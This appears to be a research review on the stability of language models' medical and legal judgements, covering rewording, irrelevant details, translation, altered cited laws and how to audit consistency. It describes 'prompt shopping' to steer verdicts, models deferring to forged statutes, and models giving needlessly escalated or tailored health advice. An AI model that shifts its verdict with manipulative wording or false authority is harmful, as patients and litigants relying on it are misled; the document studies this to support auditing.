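| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% | −1.3 |

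Physicians also lost 5 points on the colourful posts, so some of the models' loss is not unique to models. GPT-4o lost twice as much, Qwen nearly three times as much, and Llama about the same. The physicians' loss is probably overstated, because their answers to the original posts helped set the answer key, which raised their starting score.

The physicians' loss also raises the possibility that some rewrites changed medically relevant information, since an anxious or emphatic patient may really be in more pain. Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases in the last column, where the physician panel's judgements had not changed, and the models still lost accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6% under the uncertain tone.

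That column is a poor comparison between models and physicians, however, because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians' majority was stable. DeepSeek's figure of −14.2 also calls for caution, because its changes on the three questions (−0.7, −12.5 and −19.5) average −10.9. The column does show that models change their recommendations on cases where a panel of physicians would not.

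Chance probably had a small effect on these results. Gourabathina and colleagues ran each model three times at a very low or zero temperature and took the majority answer, but did not rerun the unchanged texts as a control. The figures understate the instability in one respect, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A net loss of 10 points means at least 10% of the verdicts changed.

Changing the gender had less effect on most of the models. It lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any question, and GPT-4o's by 3.4 points on average. Qwen's accuracy fell by 10.4 points and DeepSeek's by 15.0.

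Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. One patient wrote about stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. None of the five models recommended a test or referral for the original message, but all five did after a rewrite added a few hedges such as "might" and "possibly". A majority of the physicians judged that neither version called for a test or referral.

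*The Medium is the Message* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, tested these kinds of rewriting along with trivial changes such as extra white space. The newer study compares the models' answers with a large set of physician readings, which gives a sense of how much variation is normal. Its models are all old now, so the test would have to be repeated on current ones to learn whether they still react to "really" and "maybe".

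### Irrelevant details and the framing of the task

Medical records contain many facts that are irrelevant to a given decision. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether such facts change a model's estimate of how likely a psychiatric patient is to need hospital care. They invented 50 patients with 15 relevant features each, such as age, diagnosis and hours of sleep. They then added supposedly irrelevant features, such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient likes chocolate, five at a time up to a maximum of 50.

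The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini. Each worked under four sets of instructions, which asked for a plain score, a logical analysis, attention to the human consequences, or an expert's clinical judgement. With five runs of every combination, the audit produced 44,000 scores. For each patient, the researchers measured instability as

$$\Delta_t = \left|\bar{r}_t - \bar{r}_0\right|$$

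where $\bar{r}_0$ is the average score over five runs on the original record and $\bar{r}_t$ is the average after $t$ batches of irrelevant features.

The abstract describes increased instability across all models and prompts, but the detailed results are more mixed. Instability grew significantly with the number of added features in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or in 8 under the paper's stricter threshold, which corrects for multiple tests. The increase was significant under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini but under only one for Gemini, where it missed the stricter threshold.

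Panda and colleagues also report that the first five irrelevant features caused the largest jump, and infer that ordinary records may already contain enough noise to make models unreliable. Chance alone could produce such a jump. Two averages of five runs will differ a little even if nothing in the record has changed, and because $\Delta$ ignores the direction of the difference, these accidental gaps never cancel out. If a model's scores for one unchanged record have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is

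$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.5\,\sigma.$$

A model whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points would therefore show an average "instability" of 2 points even with no irrelevant features. A second set of runs on the original record would have measured this baseline. Chance is a less plausible explanation for instability that keeps growing as features are added, so the result for GPT-4o mini is more convincing than the initial jump.

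The significance tests show that scores changed, but not that they changed enough to alter an admission decision. Some of the added features may also be relevant after all, since a psychiatrist might reasonably want to know whether the patient exercises and is in a relationship.

The models' explanations are more troubling than the scores. In one explanation, a driving licence raised the risk by 0.5 because it was a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence". In another, picking up litter lowered the risk because it was a sign of a healthy lifestyle. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect how the models reached their scores, but a busy reader could mistake them for clinical reasoning.

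Instability also varied with the instructions. It was highest on average when they called for a logical analysis and lowest when they asked for clinical judgement. The logical-analysis instructions told the model to put a number on every feature, which left it little room to treat chocolate as irrelevant. This may be why instability was higher.

### Recommending a treatment and rating it

A model can also be inconsistent across two tasks that should draw on the same judgement. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 invented mental-health cases. The models included some of the newest in this research, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For the same cases, 29 of the models also rated long lists of treatments from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent).

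Depending on the model, 3% to 14% of recommendations were for treatments that the same model had rated below zero. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share, because it recommended a wide range of treatments and rated many of them low.

The ratings and free-text answers seem to contradict each other mainly because models were asked to rate whether a treatment would be a good *first* choice, while their free-text answers often included second and third choices and attached conditions. Models mentioned benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that can cause dependence, in 541 answers about generalised anxiety. All but two of these answers warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that the drugs were not a first choice. A doctor who read the whole answer would rarely have found that it contradicted the rating.

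The form of the question had a much larger effect. With the open question "What would you recommend for this patient?", the share of recommendations that a model had rated below zero fell to between 0% and 7%. Models suggested deep brain stimulation, which involves implanting electrodes, in 13% of answers to the open question about obsessive-compulsive disorder, and in 95% when asked whether they would recommend any procedures. They nearly always reserved it for patients whom other treatments had failed. These are different questions, so the change doesn't count as wording instability, but a doctor who asks narrowly should expect to hear about options that the model would seldom suggest in answer to an open question.

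Advice also depended on who seemed to be asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case three times, as a clinician's terse notes, a relative's plain prose and a patient's hurried typing. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. In reply to the open question, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models suggested it in all three runs for the clinician and in none of the three for the patient, so chance variation between runs does not explain the difference.

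Some of this difference is defensible, since a patient can't prescribe the drug. The prompts were also not quite equivalent, because the clinician's notes named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that described a disorder, while the patient's version named it in only seven. However, twenty of the models that never suggested the drug to patients still rated it favourably, at about +2 on average, when the patient described the problem. A doctor who types casually, without naming a diagnosis, might get the patient's version of the answer and not know that a fuller one existed.

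### The same question in another language

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps of researchers who disagree about whether a doctor who asks a question in German should get the same answer as a colleague who asks it in English. One camp translates medical questions, keeps the original answer key and counts any difference between languages as an error. The other argues that correct answers can depend on local guidelines, resources and customs.

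Bui and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental health, and rated depression as less severe, in Chinese than in English. Local custom seems unlikely to justify underestimating a patient's illness. But guidelines for osteoporosis do differ between countries. The American guideline combines bone density with a fracture-risk tool that uses about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use a tool that takes in bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. A model that also gives German doctors the American procedure is consistent, but its answer may be wrong for their patients.

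Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States which approach they preferred. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the culture. The 170 medical professionals were divided; the Americans leaned slightly towards adaptation, but the Europeans did not. A survey of preferences can't show which approach is better for patients, and Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested this.

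A translated prompt is not necessarily equivalent to the original, which matters when measuring instability. The explanation of how a drug works should not depend on the language of the question, but the recommended age for a screening test might, because it can differ between countries. Naming the country in the prompt would remove much of the ambiguity, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or from rural Mexico.

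### Changes of care and changes of emphasis

A change in a model's answer matters most if it would change the patient's treatment. Some measures can't detect whether it would. For *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), researchers asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average scores were high, from 0.93 to 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, but two long answers that gave opposite verdicts could still score well if they differed mainly in a single "not".

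Comparing the medical content of answers is a closer measure of instability in medical judgement. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each, through both ChatGPT and the programming interface that researchers normally use. They listed the diagnoses, tests and referrals that each answer added to the question, then divided the number of items two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap between repeated answers was about 0.65 for GPT-5.3 and about 0.62 for GPT-5.4. At 0.65, two answers that each name seven items share five or six of them.

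The answers varied far more in their sources. Two runs of GPT-5.4 on the same question shared only 17% to 18% of their cited web pages. This difference in sources is mostly a change of emphasis, since many pages give the same advice. When an answer leaves out a diagnosis or test, the change is harder to classify. Omitting one of several unlikely diagnoses may not matter, but omitting the one test that would have caught the illness could change the rest of the patient's care.

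Switching between ChatGPT and the programming interface lowered the overlap in medical content only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62 for GPT-5.3. But Pu and colleagues used fresh sessions with no stored information about the user, and they expect larger differences in ordinary use. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

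Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to interpret, but they can hide important differences and exaggerate small ones. Landon and colleagues counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, although a doctor might act on the first and call a colleague about the second. Among the models that advised waiting to restart the blood thinner, the recommended wait ranged from 4 to 14 days, a difference that matters to a patient at risk of a stroke. Some reversals, however, change little. For example, GPT-4o and Grok 3 would have discharged the pneumonia patient and repeated his blood tests within two or three days, while o1 and Claude would have kept him in and repeated them the next day.

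Numerical scores raise a similar problem. Suppose a hospital reviews every psychiatric patient whose risk score exceeds 60. An irrelevant detail that moves a score from 58 to 62 triggers a review, while a larger change from 20 to 30 does not.

Gourabathina and colleagues' three questions are the most direct measure of care in this research, because each concerns what the patient should do or receive. One case involved a cancer patient who had had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. By majority, the physicians wanted the patient seen and tested. A rewrite changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. The physicians' answer stayed the same, but GPT-4o and three of the other four models no longer recommended a visit or a test.

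## Instability measured in legal judgements

Medical researchers could compare a model's changed verdict with the majority view of a panel of physicians. In law, experts often disagree as well, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose their questions for that reason. Their early 2025 study is the baseline for later work.

### Five hundred questions that divided judges

US federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme selected 500 decisions in which one judge had dissented. They left out very short opinions, which tend to be decided on procedural grounds, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They then had OpenAI's model o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. o1 also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. They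 instructed o1 to argue both sides equally strongly and not to hint at who had won.

The researchers sent each question 20 times to each of three models at a temperature of zero, asking first for step-by-step reasoning and then for which party should prevail. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 verdicts differed from the others.

| Model | Questions with mixed verdicts | Chance that two runs conflict, averaged over all 500 questions |
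|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) | 1% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 4% to 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) | 5% to 27% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Two verdicts picked at random from a set of 20 conflict 10% of the time if the set split 19 to 1, and 53% of the time if it split 10 to 10. The low end of each range assumes that every unstable question split 19 to 1, and the high end assumes that every one split evenly. GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many questions with stability just under 100%, so their true figures are probably well below the top of the range. If a lawyer asks one question, the chance that a repeat would give the opposite verdict is therefore lower than "50.4% unstable" suggests.

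The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, though they could not set its temperature below 1. It gave mixed verdicts on 14, or 28% (±12 points). That rate is probably lower than GPT-4o's at a temperature of zero, possibly because o1 reasons for longer before it answers.

All three main models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions. About 11.5 would be expected by chance if the models' instability were independent. The correlations between the models' stability scores were also low, from 0.12 to 0.18. Most of the instability thus depended on the model rather than the question, which makes it hard for a firm to list in advance the topics on which its tool will be unstable. The 24 questions ranged from criminal law to pensions and tribal jurisdiction.

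The models also did little better than chance at matching the courts. GPT-4o agreed with the actual outcome in 53.9% of runs, Claude in 52.9% and Gemini in 46.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give a margin of about one point and conclude that the first two beat chance. But that margin assumes 10,000 independent runs, and the 20 runs on each question mostly repeat each other. Based on the 500 questions, the margin is closer to four points, so it is doubtful that any of the three differed from chance. The models agreed with each other much more often, in 70% to 79% of runs. The summaries may have favoured one party on some questions, or similar training may have given the models similar leanings. Either way, a second model's agreement would give a lawyer little evidence of how a court would rule on questions like these.

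### Two sound analyses with opposite winners

The legal expert who reviewed contradictory pairs of answers found no unsound analysis in them. One of the questions that all three models answered inconsistently concerned free speech in commercial activity. The legal test requires, among other things, that a restriction be "no more extensive than is necessary to serve the state interest". The models upheld the restriction when they concluded that it met this standard and otherwise struck it down.

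Any one of these answers could pass a careful supervising partner's review, because it contains no mistake. The verdict depends on how much weight the state's interest gets against the speaker's, and no rule fixes that weight. A very lopsided weighting would look wrong, but in a close case a range of weightings is defensible, including some that support each verdict.

The original cases had the same feature, since experienced judges wrote both a majority opinion and a dissent in each. The prompts also supplied both sides' arguments, so the models only had to weigh them. A model that had to find the law itself might make mistakes that a reader could catch. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme don't say how many pairs the expert read, so the review can't show that unsound answers are rare in general. It does show that a model's answers can be unstable without legal error. As research tools improve and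 invented cases become less common, more of the remaining inconsistency may be of this kind.

### Recall, analysis and research

*What 12,000 Tests Reveal About AI and Legal Consistency*, published in the *National Law Review* in December 2025, describes its author's later study, which varied the kind of legal work. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) did each task 1,000 times under settings chosen to make their answers as consistent as possible. The table gives the range across the models.

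| Task | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, in multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis, applying legal principles to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research, finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

These percentages are not comparable with stability, because the author ignored differences in wording but counted answers as consistent only if both their reasoning and their outcome matched. Two memos that both find a clause unenforceable, one because of its length and the other because of its geographical reach, would presumably count as inconsistent. If a question has two possible verdicts, the more common one must appear in at least half the runs, so a score of 17% can't be measuring a single yes-or-no verdict. The article doesn't explain how the author scored the similarity of the reasoning.

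Part of the drop on complex tasks may also arise because the complex versions had more subtasks, and longer ones. If a task has five parts and each independently comes out the usual way 80% of the time, all five do so only $0.8^5 = 33\%$ of the time. A model could therefore score far lower on the complex version even if it were just as consistent on each point of law.

The contrast between rows still shows that tests built from bar-exam questions would miss nearly all of this instability, and lawyers rarely need help with such questions.

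A language model can also give inconsistent results when it reads a judgment. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a test in which a model extracted the legal issues from the same set of court judgments twice, at a temperature of zero and with a fixed seed. The runs listed 78 and 83 issues, with 63 in common. Even for the shared issues, the legal references matched only partly (an F1 score of 73.2%). The comparison used raw output, before a filter that removes invented references, so the finished results would vary somewhat less.

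### Newer models and an ordinary dispute

These chat models are all old now, as are the six in which *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) found significant inconsistencies. The best evidence on a newer generation is much more favourable. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident sues the driver, her friend. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law, as the case presents it, caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

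A Wyoming court follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. The experiment used eight versions of the case, varying the court, the location of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 received the full briefs and legal sources and decided each version 25 times at a temperature of 1.

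All 200 of GPT-5's verdicts matched the answer that Klerman and Spamann considered correct, as did all of Gemini 3 Pro's. The judges matched it 52% of the time. If GPT-5 had a 1.5% chance of departing from that answer on each run, 200 matching verdicts in a row would happen about 5% of the time. A model could not have scored 100% by repeating one verdict, because the correct verdict changes with the court and the location, and always choosing Kansas would have scored 50%.

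GPT-4.1 scored 50%. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the parties lived. Its answers were completely stable, but they were wrong in every Wyoming case.

Posner and Saran's result doesn't show how GPT-5 would do on the 500 appeals questions. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its runs on the car accident but gave mixed verdicts on 43% of the appeals questions, which suggests that the accident is an easier test. But it isn't trivial, and Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single right answer. The legal materials allow a court to depart from the law of the parties' home state for several reasons. GPT-5 still chose the home state's law in all 100 South Dakota runs, so newer models can evidently be consistent even when the law leaves some discretion.

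A lawyer who relied on that consistency could still misjudge her client's chances. In the South Dakota version with a Nebraska accident and a sympathetic plaintiff, only about 18% of the judges chose the law that GPT-5 always chose. Across the experiment, the judges seemed reluctant to apply the cap, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured person. *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier experiment by Posner and Saran, found a similar gap in a war crimes appeal. In 12 of 14 replications on various models and settings, the model's decisions were closer to law students' decisions than to professional judges'.

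### Ordinary meaning and the wording of the question

Judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand its words, and some now ask a language model. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, did so in a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. He argued that models can usefully predict how people use a word because they learn from text ranging from novels to gossip and comment threads.

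Supporters have evidence for this. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in a survey about what counts as a "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated answers and the real ones. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each prompt 100 times and treated the distribution of replies as the evidence. On their approach, variation between runs is useful because people differ about whether a skateboard is a vehicle, and a single "best" reply, or the one reply a judge gets by asking once, would conceal that.

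The approach also requires the distribution to depend on the word and not on how someone phrased the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 invented insurance claims, each of which about 30 people had judged in an earlier study. They asked 15 models about every claim, using nine versions of the question. The table shows how one of the larger models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, responded to seven of the nine versions.

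| Question about the policyholder | Leaned towards "no" | Claims judged covered |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 57% | 43% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 55% | 45% |
| Is he not covered? | 87% | 87% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 99% | 1% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 93% | 93% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 47% | 47% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 92% | 8% |

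In four of the seven rows, the model leaned towards "no" for nearly every claim, so its verdict depended on what "no" meant in the question. An insurer and a policyholder could each find a wording that produced the answer they wanted, a practice that Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

Across all the models, only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. That figure overstates the inconsistency lawyers would see in ordinary use, since few would ask whether a model disagrees that someone is not covered. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on just 5 of the 138 claims, but under at least seven wordings on 125. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, verdicts were unanimous on only a third of items.

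GPT-4's answers to the plainest question predicted the human majority 83% of the time, after the researchers had chosen the best cut-off for its probabilities. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one case GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and she claims under a policy for sudden flows of water. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 matched the majority of lay people on 78% of items from real cases. Martínez considers this at least as good as the courts' own record, but Purushothama and colleagues think a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time.

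Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages to test the claim that vast amounts of text are enough. A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes of wording when it reasoned before answering, although it still diverged from human judgements. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* also suggests that the problem now varies by model. Its researchers rewrote expert legal prompts in calm and then distressed lay language and tested three frontier models. Sensitivity to the rewording varied between the models, and the least sensitive showed almost none.

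Supporters also question how critics measure instability. Choi tested models on 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that their answers were considerably sensitive to wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that he reported how widely the models' probabilities spread, not how often the verdict changed, and that people disagree with each other much more than models do. The first objection is fair, because a shift from 90% to 70% does not change which verdict is more likely. The second is less convincing, because judges use surveys to deal with the fact that people disagree, and a tool whose answers vary less than people's may misrepresent them.

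Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for judicial chambers. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries and concluded that their responses were arbitrary and inconsistent over time.

### When the cited authority is wrong

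Legal tools often retrieve documents before they answer, and lawyers paste in statutes and briefs. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) measured how much such material changes a model's answers. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the relevant laws in the prompt, and then with altered versions of those laws, in which, for example, the scope or the date of effect had been changed. The instructions allowed models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

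| Correct answers | From memory | With the true laws | With altered laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the altered text was leading the stronger models to wrong answers. On questions about implicit repeal, where a later law displaces an earlier one without naming it, Gemini's score fell from 98.8% to 4.7%.

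Molfetta and colleagues interpret this as excessive deference to authority that gets worse as models grow. Alternatively, stronger models may be better at using whatever documents they receive. The study had no human comparison, and a lawyer given a competently forged regulation might well apply it too. The most worrying cases are those in which a model would have answered correctly from memory but changed its answer, and Gemini's fall from 70.5% to 14.0% means there were many.

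The paper's claim that law is especially vulnerable is weaker. Four of the seven models scored even lower on medical questions with altered context than on the legal ones. The contrast between law and medicine comes mainly from the two GPT-OSS models, which kept more than half of their medical answers right.

These drops show how much can depend on whether a search returns the current regulation or an outdated copy. They are not wording instability, because a false statute is a relevant detail and a model should normally follow the law it is given. Arguments can also change a verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models as legal decision tools, found some evidence that the quality of the legal argument mattered as well as rhetorical skill. The effect was statistically significant in fewer than a third of the set-ups.

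### Whether a hard question should have a stable answer

A model should arguably return the same winner every time, even when three appeals judges can't agree on the case, because people in the same position should get the same treatment and be able to predict it. Courts achieve this partly through precedent. Once a court has settled a close question, it normally follows that decision in the next case. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of its earlier answers, so its answer to one client doesn't guide its answer to the next.

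Posner and Saran raise a challenge from legal realism, which holds that judges depart from formal rules for moral and policy reasons, and that the law may be better for it. This supports judicial discretion but doesn't justify random variation. A judge who avoids a damages cap out of concern for an injured plaintiff has a reason that would also apply to the next injured plaintiff, whereas no comparable reason explains why a model upholds a restriction in 11 runs and strikes it down in 9.

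The 12,000-run study similarly describes human inconsistency as patterned and a model's as random noise. That is fair when the same prompt is repeated. When the wording changes, a model's inconsistency also has patterns, as Llama's lean towards "no" shows, and a party with something to gain can exploit them.

The assessment of the case should be stable, and it may include how close the case is, since a lawyer giving advice, unlike a judge, does not have to name a winner. Suppose the arguments on a question favour party 1 only slightly. One tool writes a confident memo favouring party 1 in 55% of runs and an equally confident memo favouring party 2 in the rest. Another always writes that the question is close, that it leans towards party 1, and that it depends on whether the restriction was necessary. A client with the second tool's memo knows to consider settling. A client with either memo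 from the first tool may go to trial relying on a conclusion that another run could have reversed.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test could not distinguish between these two tools because its final prompt required a choice of one party. Some of the flips they counted may have come from answers that had described the question as close.

Models can signal difficulty when the answer format allows it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) put questions about court opinions and dissents to models and three human annotators, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. Every model chose that option more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they had agreed, and more often still when all three differed. For most models, the most common disagreement with a person was that the person took a side and the model did not. A tool that hedged on everything would be stable but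 useless, so it has to hedge on the right questions.

For a lawyer relying on one answer from a model, human disagreement may be a poor guide to whether that model would change its verdict if asked again. Judges were divided on all 500 appeals questions, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict all 20 times on 447 of them. When one model's verdict on a question varied, the other models' verdicts mostly stayed the same.

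## How to build a consistency audit

To find out how stable its tool is, a hospital or law firm has to run its own cases through the tool and count the inconsistent answers. Many of those cases have no verified correct answer.

Software testers have faced the same problem. In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's outputs relate to each other instead of whether each one is right. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a tester who doesn't know the square of a number but knows that negating the number should leave the square unchanged. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues applied a similar idea to language software with CheckList, a behavioural testing method. Its invariance tests change something irrelevant in the input and check that the output stays the same.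 A consistency audit is a test of this kind in which the verdict should stay the same.

These tests produce many false alarms. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models. Terragni gives the average failure rate as 18%. The group checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. False alarms can occur when a rewording accidentally changes the meaning or when two different outputs are both acceptable.

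### The procedure

1. Write down one decision and every verdict it can have. For chest pain these might be "admit", "observe for some hours" and "discharge". Add "too close to say" if staff would accept that answer from a colleague.
2. Choose the cases. Draw some at random from recent work and add a separate group on which experienced colleagues disagreed. Report the two groups separately, because the overall average depends on the mix.
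3. Write several equivalent prompts for each case, and a control version in which one relevant fact changes and the verdict should change with it.
4. Ask at least two professionals who have seen no model output to confirm that the equivalent prompts call for the same verdict and that the control does not.
5. Decide on the number of runs, the measures and the result that will block use. Date the document and don't edit it afterwards.
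6. Run every prompt several times, including the original wording, each time in a fresh conversation.
7. Extract the verdict from each answer without looking at which wording produced it. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately.
8. Compute the measures, and have professionals read the answers behind the flips.
9. Repeat the audit when the model, the tool or the standard prompt changes.

The audit should use the same model, settings and service that staff use. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) reports an experiment with 14 deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days. The runs differed on between 0 and 18 of the 70 prompts, depending on the deployment.

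*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends programming interfaces over websites for this kind of test, and warns researchers to account for caching by the provider. If the service stored an answer and returned it again, the model would look perfectly stable. A law firm could do most of its runs through the programming interface, then test a sample of cases in the chat window its lawyers use, with any stored memories switched on.

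### Checking that the prompts are equivalent

The audit is weakest where it assumes that reworded prompts are equivalent. If a rewording changes "resigned" to "was dismissed" and nobody notices, the audit will count a correct change of verdict as instability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what versions of a prompt must share before anyone can attribute a difference to wording: the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. A hospital that also wants to test the effect of answer format should do so in a separate comparison.

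Asking a model to write the paraphrases takes little effort, but the model can change their meaning. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword mathematical theorems that a proof-checking program had confirmed to be true. They examined 15 rewordings of connecting phrases such as "if and only if", and found that seven had turned a one-way claim ("if A, then B") into a false two-way claim ("A exactly when B"). The test marked models wrong for correctly rejecting these false claims.

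Thomas and Thomas find such errors by running several models and flagging any rewording that most of them fail after getting the original right. With nine models, the threshold is six. Models tend to have different weaknesses, so a rewording that most of them fail is probably faulty. The check caught all seven errors. On MathCheck, a published test, it flagged 4 of 129 groups of questions. Removing those four groups dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models, because it had been giving the expected answers to faulty questions.

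The check needs an answer key, and it catches a bad rewording only if the rewording changes the right answer. In a trial with deliberately bad rewordings, it caught all eight that changed the right answer and missed one that didn't. A law firm without an answer key could adapt the check by running several models and flagging any rewording that makes most of them change their usual verdict. Lawyers should then reread the flagged prompts rather than delete them automatically. Deletion would have hidden a weakness found in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, where a few hedges in a message about stomach pain changed all five models' advice but not the physicians' majority view.

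Programs can check the form of two prompts but not whether they mean the same thing. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 model judges on 880 items, using pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They used a program to confirm that both instructions in a pair allowed the same answers, that "yes" meant the same thing in both, that the vocabulary suited the task and that the two were not near-duplicates. They added these checks after withdrawing an earlier version of the test, in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers.

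Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang acknowledge that none of these checks establishes that two instructions ask for the same judgement. No independent person or model rated the 40 pairs for the current release. Models had unanimously approved the pairs, but they had consulted the code that generated them, so the researchers call that check circular and give it no weight. They also leave open whether "factually correct" and "accurate" are synonyms for a given model. Because they reworded only the instruction and left the item unchanged, they had less to check than a hospital that rewrites the patient's story, which has to check every case.

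Professionals can use either of two methods to judge whether two versions of a case call for the same verdict. They can read the versions side by side, which is quick but encourages them to look for similarities. Or separate groups can each decide one version, as physicians did in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues. That is a better test, but it takes more people, and their own disagreements add noise. Either way, they should not see the model's answers first, because someone who knows that the model changed its verdict will easily find a difference that excuses the change.

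The audit plan also needs a rule for when two readers disagree, such as dropping the prompt or asking a third reader. Even on mathematical sentences, agreement between the two annotators in *FormInv* was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Equivalent prompts should include the untidy ones that people type. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes to multiple-choice questions and recorded the largest loss of accuracy from each type of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, this loss averaged 6.5 percentage points with word-level damage, such as typos and split words, but only 0.4 with paraphrases. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the averages were 9.3 and 5.7. A model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. A hospital that relied on such paraphrases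 could miss much of the instability that tired staff would encounter.

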